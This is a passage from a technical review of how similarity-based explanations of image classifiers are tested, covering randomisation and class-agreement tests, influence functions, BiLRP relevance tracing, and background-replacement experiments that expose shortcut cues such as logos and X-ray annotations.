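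| CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2 | 30% | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 29% | 0.09 | 0.04 |

Hanawa and colleagues concluded that last-layer cosine passed the test and that all-layer cosine failed because its correlation exceeded 0.7 on some datasets. The two differ less than these results suggest. Last-layer cosine had a correlation of 0.60 on Segment, and all-layer cosine did well on CIFAR-10, the only dataset tested that has natural photographs and backgrounds.

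All-layer cosine failed on the two datasets where raw inputs were already a good guide to the class. On MNIST, images of the same digit share many pixels, so training needs to change less about which images are close together. The high correlation could then mean that the learned similarity agrees with pixel similarity, even if the score does depend on learning. Seven networks are too few to establish this, but research on saliency maps is consistent with it. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome of model randomisation tests depends on the data. Guided backpropagation, a saliency method known for failing the original test, passed a modified version in which each image contained several objects and only one determined the label.

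### What a failure and a pass mean

A random network has the same architecture as the trained one and receives the same input, but it has not been trained. If both give nearly the same ranking, the ranking largely reflects the input and the architecture. One would expect this if the early layers dominate the joined vector and stay close to the pixels. A user who saw pink neighbours under such a score would have little reason to think the network had learned anything about pink.

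A ranking that fails a randomisation test can still be useful for some purposes. In *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) computed attributions from networks with random weights, including a ResNet-9 for telling cats from dogs. They checked whether the scores predicted how the outputs of trained networks would change with different subsets of the training data. TRAK, a method that compares compressed gradients, did clearly better than chance and improved when averaged over more networks. The representer points of Yeh and colleagues, which weight similarities between last embeddings, stayed close to chance. So input and architecture alone can carry some information about which examples matter in training. A score that fails a randomisation test can't separate this information from what the network has learned.

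Passing a randomisation check is harder to interpret than failing one. The review *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes these checks as necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass them and still be uninformative. Similarity scores can do this for at least three reasons.

Training can make the background more important. If a network learns that pink predicts "dog", its embeddings of pink images will move closer together, and the trained network's ranking may have little in common with a random network's. The score then passes the test because it reflects a learned cue, even if that cue is the background. It can also pass when the last embedding contains a learned pink feature that the output weights ignore, so the test can't distinguish a shortcut in the model from a shortcut in the explanation.

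The correlation also covers the whole ranking, while a user sees only the top few images. With 5,000 training images, the top five could be identical for the trained and the random network, and the correlation would still be near zero if the other 4,995 were in unrelated orders. The puppy's pink neighbours could therefore remain in the top five after randomisation without affecting the test result. Comparing the top five directly would be a better check for this kind of explanation.

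Hanawa and colleagues randomised the entire network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* also randomises one layer at a time, leaving the others fixed. Randomising only the output layer changes neither the embeddings nor the similarities between them, so the correlation is exactly 1, even though the network's outputs are now arbitrary. Both last-layer and all-layer cosine would fail this version of the test because neither uses the output weights.

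### Does the top example belong to the right class?

The other two tests concern plausibility. In the identical class test, the most similar training example must have the class that the network predicted for the test input. An explanation like "This is a cat because a similar image was a dog" looks wrong to users, and Hanawa and colleagues worry that it could lead users to ignore a correct prediction. They cite evidence that people stop trusting algorithms after seeing them make mistakes.

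In the identical subclass test, the network is trained without seeing the original class labels. Hanawa and colleagues randomly assigned the original classes to two new classes, A and B, and trained networks to predict only A or B. For a correctly classified image of a cat, the similarity score passes if the training example it ranks as most similar is also a cat, and not, for example, a frog from the same new class. They grouped the classes at random because sensible groups, such as animals and vehicles, could favour a score that happens to match that grouping. According to *Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA* (2024), which reuses both tests, choosing training examples at random would pass each test at a rate of one divided by the number of classes, if the classes are the same size.

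| Score | Randomisation test | Same class | Same subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw input, cosine | Failed | 0.669 | 0.621 |
| Last layer, cosine | Passed | 0.888 | 0.636 |
| All layers, cosine | Failed | 0.871 | 0.738 |
| Last layer, dot product | Failed | 0.579 | 0.284 |
| Influence function | Passed | 0.372 | 0.309 |
| Loss gradient, dot product | Passed | 0.701 | 0.403 |
| Loss gradient, cosine | Passed | 0.996 | 0.753 |

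Hanawa and colleagues report these average success rates and, based on them, recommend the cosine similarity of loss gradients. But the averages don't all cover the same models. Those for raw inputs and loss gradients include logistic regressions as well as the seven neural networks, while those for embeddings include only the networks, because logistic regressions have no hidden layers. On the seven networks alone, gradient cosine drops to about 0.72 in the subclass test, slightly below all-layer cosine at 0.74. Raw-input cosine and last-layer cosine are nearly equal in this comparison, at 0.64 and 0.63.

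It may seem strange that the last embedding is no better than the raw input at finding another cat. But the network only had to separate A from B, and the earlier discussion of neural collapse suggests that its last embedding will lose other differences. MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-10 shows this clearly. Last-layer cosine found the right class every time in the ten-class version, but the right subclass only 32% of the time in the two-class version. Picking any image from the correct new class would give about 20% if the classes split evenly. All-layer cosine reached 71%, so the earlier layers had kept much of the information that the last one had lost. (Hanawa and colleagues had pre-trained their CIFAR-10 networks on the full training set. If this used the ten original labels, the networks had already learned the subclasses.)

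A high subclass score therefore doesn't necessarily indicate faithfulness. If a network treats all members of class A alike, a frog explains the prediction "A" as accurately as a cat does, and a score that always selects a cat uses information that doesn't affect the decision. Hanawa and colleagues respond that explanations should be plausible to any user, including one who doesn't see why a frog and a cat belong together. They accept that the test makes no sense if the network ignores subclasses, but argue from plots of the embeddings that their networks capture them, at least imperfectly. These plots show all hidden layers joined together, so they are evidence that the subclasses are present somewhere in the network but don't show whether the output depends on them.

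Neither test is much good at detecting reliance on background. The class test would reject the pink vase as a neighbour for the dog, but it would accept another dog on a pink background even if the background caused the match. Backgrounds also differ between classes in ordinary datasets, so a score that matched blue skies would find many birds for a bird in flight, along with some aeroplanes.

### Why dot products and influence functions did badly

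An influence function estimates how much the loss on a test input would rise if one training example were missing from the training set. It multiplies the two loss gradients together, with the inverse of the loss's matrix of second derivatives in between. Hanawa and colleagues rewrote this score, and two others based on gradients, as ordinary dot products of suitably transformed feature vectors $\phi$. They could then explain the failures of all the dot-product scores with one inequality. An unsuitable training example $j$ outranks a suitable example $i$ whenever

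$$\lVert\phi_i\rVert < \lVert\phi_j\rVert \cos(\phi_{\text{test}}, \phi_j)$$

The left-hand side is the highest score example $i$ could get, divided by the length of the test vector. Example $i$ gets this score when it points in exactly the same direction as the test vector. Suppose $i$ has length 1 and $j$ has length 20. A cosine of 0.06 is then enough for $j$ to score higher than $i$, because 20 × 0.06 = 1.2, which is more than 1. This is why the influence function and the gradient dot product kept selecting the few CIFAR-10 images mentioned earlier, which have unusually long vectors.

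Unusual examples tend to have long loss gradients. The gradient grows with the network's error, so a training image the network still gets wrong has a longer gradient than a typical one, other things being equal. This fits the examples Hanawa and colleagues show, in which these scores select atypical images.

Cosine similarity removes the effect of vector length, and using it often repaired the failed scores. On MNIST, the small convolutional network's class score for the influence function rose from 0.09 to 0.82. On CIFAR-10 it rose only from 0.10 to 0.12, barely above chance, so vector length can't be the whole explanation. Part of the problem could be that the matrix of second derivatives is hard to approximate for neural networks, but the experiments didn't isolate this effect.

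These tests do not show that influence functions fail at their original purpose, since the training example whose removal would do the most damage need not look like the test input. They show that this example is often a poor one to present as similar, which is the only use Hanawa and colleagues set out to evaluate.

### How labels help loss gradients

Gradient cosine scores 0.996 on the class test, compared with 0.888 for embeddings, but computing a loss gradient requires a label, so the gradients contain information that embeddings lack. Hanawa and colleagues used the correct label for each training example and the network's own prediction for the test input, and the class test then checks whether those two labels match.

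A network with two classes shows how the label affects the score. Let $f$ be the last embedding, $p$ the predicted probability of "dog", and $y$ the label, which is 1 for a dog and 0 for a vase. For the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient with respect to the output weights (ignoring the offset) is

$$\nabla_w \ell = (p - y)\,f$$

This gradient is the prediction error times the embedding. The error is negative for every dog, since $p$ is below 1, and positive for every vase. The cosine similarity of two such gradients is therefore the cosine similarity of their embeddings, multiplied by $-1$ if the labels differ.

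The toy embeddings from earlier show the effect. The test image is the dog on a pink background, with embedding (3, 4), and the training set now also includes an image of a small dog on pink, with embedding (1, 4).

| Compared with (3, 4) | Vase on pink, (0, 4) | Dog on grass, (8, 0) | Small dog on pink, (1, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine of embeddings | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.92 |
| Cosine of final-layer loss gradients | −0.8 | 0.6 | 0.92 |

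Without the small dog, embedding similarity would rank the vase first and fail the class test, while gradient similarity would rank the dog on grass first and pass. But the label only moves the vase to the bottom; the order of the dogs doesn't change, and the small dog on pink is still first. If the embedding gives the background too much weight, the final-layer loss gradient does too, and the class test can't detect it.

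With more than two classes, the prediction error becomes a vector $r$, the predicted probabilities minus a vector with 1 for the labelled class and 0 elsewhere. Hanawa and colleagues derived the corresponding result for logistic regression, where the input $x$ takes the place of the embedding:

$$\cos(\nabla \ell, \nabla \ell') = \cos(r, r')\cos(x, x')$$

The first factor is never negative for two examples with the same label, but it can be negative for examples with different labels. It also contains some information about the network's decision beyond the label, because it is larger when the network gives probability to the same wrong classes for both examples. Hanawa and colleagues found that this factor also largely separated same-class from different-class pairs in their CIFAR-10 network, where the gradient covers all layers.

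On its own, the factor $\cos(r, r')$ was no better than chance in the subclass test. With only A and B as labels, it is either 1 or −1, so all examples of the predicted class are tied. The final layer's part of the gradient then ranks those examples just as last-layer cosine does. Gradient cosine still found the right subclass for 54% of MobileNetV2's test images, compared with 32% for last-layer cosine. Whatever part of that gain doesn't come from removing neighbours with the wrong label has to come from the gradients of earlier layers.

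Labels may also have helped gradient scores pass the randomisation test. A random network will often predict a different class for the test input, and if that prediction is used as the label, examples of a different class move to the top of the ranking. The ranking would then change a great deal even if the similarity between images did not.

### Do the tests measure faithfulness?

Engel and colleagues call agreement with the correct class a "flawed" and "insufficient" way to evaluate a kernel, because the kernel is supposed to reflect the network's behaviour. Their detailed argument is about test accuracy, another common measure. A surrogate can match the network's accuracy while making mistakes on different images. Class agreement has a similar weakness. A method that picks a random training image from the predicted class would score 1.000, higher than gradient cosine, using only the network's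 prediction. Engel and colleagues instead measure the rank correlation between a surrogate's output and the network's.

Hanawa and colleagues partly anticipated this. They assigned the class and subclass tests to plausibility and used only the randomisation test for faithfulness. They present all three as minimal requirements, which can rule a score out but can't certify it, and they concede in their conclusion that the tests cover limited aspects of both properties. This is a good defence of the tests as filters. If a score's top example usually has the wrong class, as it did for the influence function, few users will find the explanation convincing, however faithful it is.

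The defence is weaker for their recommendation. They recommend gradient cosine in practice because it was the only score they judged to do well on all three tests. But last-layer cosine also passed the randomisation test, and much of its deficit in the class test could come from not having the labels. Gradient cosine's higher success rate therefore doesn't show that it better explains the network's decisions.

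The tests are still in use. The documentation of quanda, a software toolkit for evaluating training-data attribution, lists the class and subclass tests, and the package's PyPI page also includes the randomisation test. Both describe class agreement as expected "if the attributions are based on similarity". This condition matters because an example from another class could be a valid choice for a method that aims to predict the effects of training examples.

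## Which features of two images make the network treat them as similar?

A randomisation test shows whether a ranking depends on training, but not whether the dogs or the pink backgrounds made two photographs similar. Researchers have two main ways to find out. They can trace a similarity score back to pairs of regions, one from each image, or they can change one property of an image, such as its colour or background, and measure how much the score drops.

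### Tracing a score back to pairs of regions

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), introduced in 2015, divides a network's output among the parts of its input. *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (Eberle, Büttner and colleagues, 2020) extended LRP to similarity scores with a method called BiLRP.

A similarity score needs its own method because a pink wall in one photograph raises the dot product only if the other photograph also contains something pink. This is easiest to see when the embedding is a linear function $Wx$ of the pixels. The dot product of two embeddings is then

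$$y(x, x') = \sum_{i,i'} \left(W_{:,i}\cdot W_{:,i'}\right) x_i\, x'_{i'}$$

where $W_{:,i}$ is the column of weights for pixel $i$. Every term contains one pixel from each image, and no term belongs to one image alone. A heat map over a single image can't display this. *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (2025) makes the same complaint about most explanations of CLIP, a model that compares images with captions, and cites user studies in which people needed to see the pairwise effects to understand such models.

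Real networks are nonlinear, so BiLRP takes three steps. It first writes the similarity score as a sum of products of embedding coordinates, $y = \sum_m \phi_m(x)\,\phi_m(x')$.

It then applies LRP to each coordinate of each image separately. LRP starts from the value of the coordinate and passes it down through the network, and each unit divides what it receives among the units below it, in proportion to their contributions. For a layer of ReLU units the rule is

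$$R_{jm} = \sum_k \frac{c_{jk}}{\sum_{l} c_{lk}}\,R_{km}, \qquad c_{jk} = a_j\left(w_{jk} + \gamma\max(w_{jk}, 0)\right)$$

Here $c_{jk}$ is the contribution of the lower unit $j$ to the higher unit $k$, $a_j$ is the activation of $j$, $w_{jk}$ is the weight from $j$ to $k$, and $R_{km}$ is the share of coordinate $m$ that $k$ has received. The sum over $l$ covers all lower units. The user chooses $\gamma \geq 0$, which gives positive contributions extra weight. At the input layer, every pixel has a share of the coordinate's value.

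The last step multiplies each pixel's share in one image by each pixel's share in the other and adds up the products over the coordinates:

$$R_{ii'} = \sum_m R_{im}(x)\,R_{i'm}(x')$$

In the toy embeddings from earlier, the first entry represents dog-like shape and the second represents pink. The test image, the dog on a pink background, is (3, 4), and the training image, the small dog on pink, is (1, 4), so their dot product is 3 × 1 + 4 × 4 = 19. Each image has two regions, the dog and the background. Suppose LRP traces the test image's shape entry entirely to the dog and its pink entry entirely to the background. In the training image, the dog's coat reflects some pink light, so 1 of the 4 units of pink comes from the dog and 3 come from the background.

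| | Training image: dog | Training image: background |
|---|---|---|
| Test image: dog | 3 × 1 + 0 × 1 = 3 | 3 × 0 + 0 × 3 = 0 |
| Test image: background | 0 × 1 + 4 × 1 = 4 | 0 × 0 + 4 × 3 = 12 |

The four entries add up to 19. The two dogs account for 3 of that, and the other 16 involves the test image's background. A person comparing the two photographs would probably attribute their similarity to the dogs. Dividing each entry by the product of the two vectors' lengths breaks down the cosine similarity, 0.92, in the same way.

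The procedure needs one backward pass for each embedding coordinate of each image. This takes far less computation than tracking every pair of units through every layer, but it is still slow for large embeddings. Eberle and colleagues therefore projected the features of VGG-16, an older image classifier, onto 100 random directions before tracing them.

### The breakdown depends on the propagation rule

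Many different sets of entries would add up to the same score. Suppose one coordinate has the value 4 because the background adds 8 and the dog subtracts 4. With $\gamma = 0$, LRP gives the background 8 and the dog −4. With $\gamma = 0.5$, which Eberle and colleagues used for some of the early layers of VGG-16, the contributions count as 12 and −4, so the background gets 6 and the dog −2. If two images share this split, the coordinate adds 16 to their dot product under either rule, but the entry for the two backgrounds is 64 under the first rule and 36 under the second. (The two dogs also get a positive entry, because the product of two negative shares is positive.)

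To find out which rule works best, Eberle and colleagues trained a small network to count the matches between two sequences of six digits. A correct explanation for this task has to connect the matching digits. BiLRP came closest to this pattern when $\gamma$ was small but above zero. With $\gamma = 0$, it also produced negative entries that should not have been there. A cruder method that multiplied the inputs together without using the network's output couldn't separate matching digits from the rest. This is decent evidence that BiLRP can work, but nobody has a reference explanation for photographs, and a setting that works for a small network comparing digits may not work for a deep network comparing photographs.

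The survey *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025) compares BiLRP with another tracing method, integrated Jacobians. Both methods multiply one matrix per input, but integrated Jacobians build those matrices by averaging over a series of interpolated inputs, while BiLRP uses layer-by-layer rules. The proof that BiLRP's entries add up to the score covers only ReLU networks without offsets, which excludes most networks in practical use.

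There are far too many pairs of pixels to draw, so researchers merge pixels into patches and leave out pairs with entries close to zero. Leaving out these pairs could hide a shortcut. In the 8 × 8 grid from earlier, the dog covers 16 positions and the background covers 48. If the toy entries are spread evenly, the 12 units for the two backgrounds cover 48 × 48 = 2,304 pairs, at about 0.005 each, while the 3 units for the two dogs cover 256 pairs, at about 0.012 each. A picture that omits everything below 0.01 would show only the connections between the dogs, even though they supply less than a sixth of the score. Adding up the entries by region, as in the table, avoids this problem.

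### Expected and unexpected matches

Eberle and colleagues applied BiLRP to pairs of ordinary photographs, computing similarity from the last VGG-16 features before the classifier. Two birds matched at the eyes and two aeroplanes at their front ends, as one would hope. But a horse's muzzle matched a sheep's head. In another pair, each photograph showed a large animal, but the similarity came from a small white calf at the side of the first. In a pair of cluttered images that each contained a cat, the cats didn't match at all.

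Some of the similarity unexpectedly came from the background. Frames from the same sports video had similar embeddings, which would normally suggest that the network recognises a player who moves or turns. But BiLRP traced a sizable part of the similarity between two football frames to a stationary corner flag behind the player, and in a golf video it highlighted a small red object in the grass that hadn't moved either.

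The matches also depended on the layer. For photographs of faces, similarity in the last layer came from a few features, such as the eyes or the nose, while a middle layer drew on more of the face. Eberle and colleagues suspected that the last layer had discarded too much information. A linear classifier distinguishing 605 people was right 62% of the time with the middle layer's features, but only 19% with the last layer's. Here BiLRP led to a prediction that a separate experiment confirmed, which supports the method better than a plausible picture does.

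### X-rays matched by their annotations

Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) used BiLRP to look for shortcuts in networks that learn embeddings without class labels. Their paper, *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, is named after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from the people around it. According to BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where several of the researchers work, the study later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*.

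The medical example uses PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on radiology images and captions. CLIP itself learned from a large collection of images and texts on the internet. It has an image encoder and a text encoder, and its training pulls each image's embedding towards that of its accompanying text. To simulate the shortage of data early in the pandemic, Kauffmann and colleagues combined two collections of chest X-rays. One contained 2,597 images that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had collected between 1992 and 2015, so none could show COVID-19. The other, hosted on GitHub, contained 535 images from many sources, of which 342 were positive for COVID-19.

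A linear classifier on PubMedCLIP's embeddings reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on positive and negative images) of 88.6%. It classified every NIH test image correctly. On the GitHub images, its balanced accuracy was 75.2%, and it classified 40% of the images from people without COVID-19 as positive. There were only 25 such images, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 23% to 59%, and even 23% would be bad for a diagnostic tool.

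BiLRP traced the similarity between COVID-positive X-rays to text-like annotations that appeared on both images. Ordinary LRP showed that annotations also supported the classifier's decisions. For negative images, the important annotations were in the upper right corner. Most negative training images came from the NIH collection, whose annotations differed from those in the GitHub collection. A negative image from GitHub therefore lacked the marks that the classifier associated with healthy patients, which could explain the false positives.

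In this case, the same cue affected both the similarity and the decision. The classifier was a linear support vector machine. Apart from an offset, its score is a weighted sum of dot products with the training images, as in representer point selection. BiLRP breaks down these same dot products, so a cue that dominates them will usually affect the decision, unless the weights of positive and negative training images cancel it out. The effect of the annotations didn't cancel out because they differed between the groups.

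The evidence for annotations in particular is incomplete. The two collections probably differ in other ways, and a classifier could use any of those differences to recognise an NIH image. Erasing the annotations and classifying the X-rays again would be a more direct test, but Kauffmann and colleagues report no such experiment.

Unlike a breakdown of accuracy by source, BiLRP can reveal the problem when the source of each image is unknown. But a person still has to look at the maps and recognise that something is wrong. *From What to How* (2025) tries to automate that step for CLIP. It divides the image–text similarity among components inside the network and flags those whose influence doesn't fit the expected concept.

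### Trucks, fish and the role of pretraining

Kauffmann and colleagues also studied CLIP, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, three general-purpose networks. SimCLR and Barlow Twins are trained on images alone to produce similar embeddings for two differently cropped and recoloured versions of the same image. The researchers trained two linear classifiers on each network's embeddings, one for eight kinds of truck and the other for sixteen kinds of fish. For comparison, they used a network with the same architecture trained with class labels.

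BiLRP traced CLIP's similarity between two photographs of garbage trucks to a text logo in the lower left corner of both, while SimCLR and Barlow Twins matched the trucks. The researchers then added a similar logo to all 400 test images. For photographs of fish held by people, all three networks matched the people and barely responded to the fish, with CLIP focusing on faces and the other two on bodies. To measure the effect on fish classification, the researchers kept only test images that contained people and reweighted the classes so that the presence of a person no longer indicated the species.

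| Embeddings from | Trucks, original | Trucks, logo on every image | Fish, original | Fish, images with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| Training with labels | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% |

The truck result is convincing because only CLIP lost more than a point of accuracy, as expected from BiLRP. Other kinds of truck mislabelled as garbage trucks made up 55.1% of CLIP's errors, compared with less than 15% for each of the other networks. CLIP had the highest accuracy on the original images, so anyone who looked only at those scores would naturally have chosen it.

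The fish result is weaker than it looks in the table. On images without people, SimCLR's accuracy was 78.4%, about the same as with people. The two groups together make up the original test set, where accuracy was 82.2%, so at least part of the drop must come from reweighting the classes. The same is true of CLIP and the network trained with labels. Barlow Twins shows the clearest difference, with 81.1% accuracy on images without people and 75.6% on images with them. The types of error are better evidence. In more than 70% of their errors, SimCLR and Barlow Twins misclassified the image as one of the six species that people most often hold in the original photographs, compared with 55.4% for the network trained with labels.

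Kauffmann and colleagues attribute the difference in the networks' cues mainly to the pretraining task. Text and faces help CLIP match an image to its caption, so they strongly influence its embeddings. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to match two crops of the same image. A person in the middle is likely to appear in both crops and is enough to match them, whereas a logo in the corner is often cut off. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the task's effect, because CLIP was also trained on different data.

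A task unrelated to the classification the user cares about can therefore make a similarity score depend on a cue. The effect also extends to every classifier later built on the embeddings. The network trained with labels relied more on the trucks and the fish, but it wrongly matched different parts of the same kind of object, such as the wheels of one truck and the roof of another.

### Removing the features that respond to text

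If text-sensitive features cause CLIP's errors on trucks with a logo, removing them should restore its accuracy. Kauffmann and colleagues looked for these features in an early layer of CLIP's image encoder. A convolutional layer produces feature maps, each recording how strongly one pattern appears at every position in the image. They removed the maps that responded most to text and measured the accuracy again.

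| Feature maps removed | Original trucks | Logo on every image |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.0% | 80.5% |
| 1 | 85.0% | 83.8% |
| 2 | 84.8% | 84.0% |
| 5 | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| 10 | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| 20 | 81.2% | 81.2% |

Removing a single map recovered most of the loss, and removing five recovered all of it without worsening the result on the original images. Removing twenty made both figures worse, presumably because the extra maps also carried useful information. The whole effect was 18 of 400 images, so the differences between neighbouring rows mean little. Still, the experiment changes a suspected cause and measures the result, which a relevance map can't do.

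A similar repair worked for a method that compares images pixel by pixel. To find manufacturing defects, Kauffmann and colleagues compared photographs of products with defect-free training images and flagged those that were too far from their nearest neighbours. The squared Euclidean distance between two images is a sum over pixels, so each pixel's contribution is easy to see. Most of the distance came from the defects, but a noticeable part came from fine detail in irrelevant areas, including the background. When the researchers switched to a resizing method that smooths away fine detail, the share of defects that the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%. Its F1 score, which combines missed defects and false alarms, fell from 0.92 to 0.80. Blurring all images before training brought it back to 0.93.

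### Changing one property at a time

Relevance maps show which parts of two images produce a match, but not always which features of those parts are responsible. If the heads of two birds match, the reason could be their colour, shape or feather pattern. In *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020) distinguished between these possibilities for ProtoPNet, the bird classifier that compares patches of a photograph with learned prototypes.

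They edited every image in five ways. To reduce contrast, they blended the image with its average grey level, and to reduce saturation, they blended it with a greyscale copy. They shifted the hue of each pixel, distorted shapes by displacing pixels along a sine wave, and weakened texture with a filter that removes fine detail but preserves outlines. The importance of property $i$ for the match between image $k$ and prototype $j$ is the drop in the similarity score:

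$$\phi_{\text{local}}^{i,j,k} = g_{j,k} - \hat g_{i,j,k}$$

where $g$ is the score for the original image and $\hat g$ the score for the edited one at the same position. For an overall description of a prototype, they averaged the drops over the training images and weighted each by its original score $g_{j,k}$. Without the weights, the many images that don't contain the prototype would pull the average towards zero.

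ProtoPNet's logarithmic similarity score is much more sensitive to an edit when the match is close than when it is poor. If an edit raises the squared distance $d^2$ from 0.1 to 0.3, the score drops from about 2.40 to 1.47. The same increase of 0.2 in a poor match, from 1.1 to 1.3, lowers the score only from 0.65 to 0.57. The average of the two drops is 0.50, or 0.75 if each drop is weighted by its original score. A large importance score can therefore mean that the property matters a great deal or only that the match was very close before the edit.

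Nauta and colleagues trained a ProtoPNet with 2,000 prototypes, which classified 78.3% of the test images correctly. The importance scores were mostly positive, so weakening a property usually weakened the match. Scores for hue, shape and texture varied most between prototypes, especially those for hue. Saturation and contrast had only moderate effects throughout.

The explanations were most useful for prototypes whose appearance is misleading. One appears to show a webbed foot, but its score depended mainly on hue, and its best matches in other species had red feet. Hue mattered little for another that appears to show a red eye, and its best matches in other species had dark and light stripes around the eye. Four prototypes of the white pelican look nearly the same to a person, but one depended mostly on shape and contrast, two on hue and one on texture.

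The pelican also shows how easily such scores can be misread. Nauta and colleagues considered the importance of hue reasonable because the bird is white, but shifting the hue doesn't change white or grey pixels, which have none. The drop must have come from something else in the picture, perhaps the orange beak.

The scores also depend on the strength of the edits. Nauta and colleagues adjusted all five so that, on average, each moved the network's embeddings by the same small distance. This allows prototypes to be compared, but it makes the scores a poor guide to which property the network relies on most overall, because a network that was unusually sensitive to hue would have received a weaker hue edit. The researchers acknowledge that the edits also overlap, since a filter that removes texture can blur shapes.

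To check the overall scores, they computed them once from the training images and once from the test images, and they report no significant difference. But they support this with extremely small p-values from a Welch t-test, which would normally indicate that the two sets of scores differ. Either the numbers or the interpretation must be wrong, so this check adds little.

### Replacing the background

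Shifting the hue of a whole photograph changes both the object and the background. To measure the effect of the background alone, one has to replace it and leave the object untouched. Kobs and Hotho (2022), in *On Background Bias in Deep Metric Learning*, did this with networks trained only to place similar images close together. In one example, a photograph of a bicycle against a white backdrop retrieved only images with white backgrounds. After they put the same bicycle in front of a brick wall, it retrieved images with brick-like patterns.

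For the full experiment, a second network located the main object in each test image and produced a mask $M$, with 1 for the object and 0 for everything else. The edited image combines the original image $I$ with a new background $B$:

$$I' = M \odot I + (1 - M) \odot B$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. (The printed formula has $I$ in both terms, which would leave the image unchanged and is clearly a misprint.) The new backgrounds came from a set of 100 stock photographs of plain colours, gradients and abstract patterns.

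Kobs and Hotho used a score called MAP@R to measure how well each image's nearest neighbours matched its class. For an image with $R$ correct matches in the collection, the score is computed over the $R$ nearest neighbours and reaches 100% if all are correct. They tested three datasets and five training losses. The table gives the results for the contrastive loss, which pulls images of the same class together and pushes others apart. The last two columns are for networks trained with random backgrounds.

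| Dataset | Original backgrounds | Replaced backgrounds | Trained on random backgrounds: original | Trained on random backgrounds: replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car models | 15.2% | 13.3% | 16.4% | 16.3% |
| Bird species | 20.3% | 12.5% | 19.4% | 15.5% |
| Products on eBay | 38.0% | 4.2% | 31.5% | 24.1% |

Replacing the backgrounds reduced the original score by 13% for cars, 38% for birds and 89% for products, and the other loss functions gave a similar pattern. Kobs and Hotho think the size of the drop depends on how much the background reveals about the class. Sellers often photograph a product several times in the same place, so images from the same eBay page tend to share a background. Birds of one species share a habitat, while the same model of car appears in many places.

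Training on random backgrounds removed nearly all of the drop for cars and much of it for products. It also lowered the score for products on the original images from 38.0% to 31.5%. Kobs and Hotho conclude that the higher score had depended on the background and was a misleading measure of how well the network recognises products.

An object pasted onto a stock photograph has unnatural edges and lighting, and a network may respond to those instead of to the missing background. The masks also cut off up to 10% of the object. Training on random backgrounds can't show whether the editing or the missing background is responsible, because it both exposes the network to pasted objects and makes the background uninformative. The comparison between datasets is more reassuring, because all three went through the same editing and the drop for cars was relatively small. Artefacts would have to be far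 worse for products to account for a drop of 89%.

Every image received a new background, including those in the collection that the network searched. Two images of the same product therefore lost their common background, and about one in a hundred unrelated images got the same new background as the query. Some of the drop could come from these false matches. They would still indicate that the network relies on the background, but the size of the drop depends partly on how many backgrounds the researchers used.

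Retrieval precision is an average over many images, so explaining one neighbour requires a different test. A user would replace the background of the test image and recompute its similarity to that neighbour. In the toy example, replacing pink with grass moves the test embedding from (3, 4) to (3, 0). Its dot product with the small dog on pink falls from 19 to 3, and the drop of 16 equals the sum of the BiLRP entries for the test image's background. Background replacement and BiLRP agree here because the example is linear. They may disagree in a deep network, and a large disagreement would be a reason to distrust at least one of them.

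With cosine similarity, an edit changes the similarity to all the neighbours at once. Removing the pink lowers the similarity to the small dog on pink from 0.92 to 0.24 and raises the similarity to the large dog on grass, (8, 0), from 0.6 to 1. The dog is unchanged, but shape now makes up the whole vector.

More recent methods avoid pasting. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) groups the patches of an image into regions and scores each region by how much CLIP's image–text similarity falls when it is removed. In *Explaining Image Similarity with Automatically Extracted Concept Activation Vectors*, Roberts, Bevandić and colleagues (2026) leave the pixels unchanged and move the embeddings along directions that stand for concepts such as a colour or a texture. They find these directions automatically with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild each embedding from a small number of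 components. They then measure how the similarity changes, either for one pair of images or for a whole group. This avoids unnatural images, but the shifted embedding may be one that no real image would produce, and someone still has to decide what each direction represents.

### When the similarity and the decision differ

Both approaches explain a similarity score, which may depend on something that doesn't affect the class decision. The shape-driven and pink-driven toy networks from earlier have identical embeddings, so BiLRP would give the same table for both, with 16 of the 19 units involving the test image's background, even though only the pink-driven one uses pink to recognise dogs. The same caution applies in reverse to pixel maps of training influence, which explain a different quantity.

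ProtoPNet is a partial exception because its class scores are weighted sums of its similarity scores. If the similarity to a prototype drops, the class score changes by the size of the drop times that prototype's weight. For an ordinary classifier, one has to examine the decision separately. With relevance propagation, one has to run a second trace starting from the class score, as Kauffmann and colleagues did for the X-ray, truck and fish classifiers. With an edited image, one only has to record the change in the class score along with the change in similarity.

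The logo experiment came closest to this double measurement on real photographs. Adding the logo lowered the accuracy of the classifier built on CLIP, and in a t-SNE plot CLIP's embeddings of trucks with the logo formed separate clusters from those without it. For SimCLR and Barlow Twins, the logo had little visible effect on the plot and hardly any on accuracy. In each of the three networks, the similarity and the decision either both changed with the logo or both barely changed. But the classifiers were linear functions of the embeddings, and the logo had helped predict one of the classes in their training data. A background that predicts nothing would be a harder test, because it would not help a classifier even if the embeddings contained it.

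## Do attributions find the training images that taught the network a known shortcut?

Kauffmann and colleagues could measure the effect of a logo on CLIP because they had added the logo to the test images. Adding a cue to the training images as well gives researchers a known right answer for testing an attribution method, which ordinary photographs lack. To create such a cue, called a planted shortcut, they put an artificial mark on some training images, all with the same label, and train a network on the full training set. They then put the mark on test images from other classes. If the network gives those images the label that went with the mark, it learned this from the marked training images, and an attribution method should rank them first.

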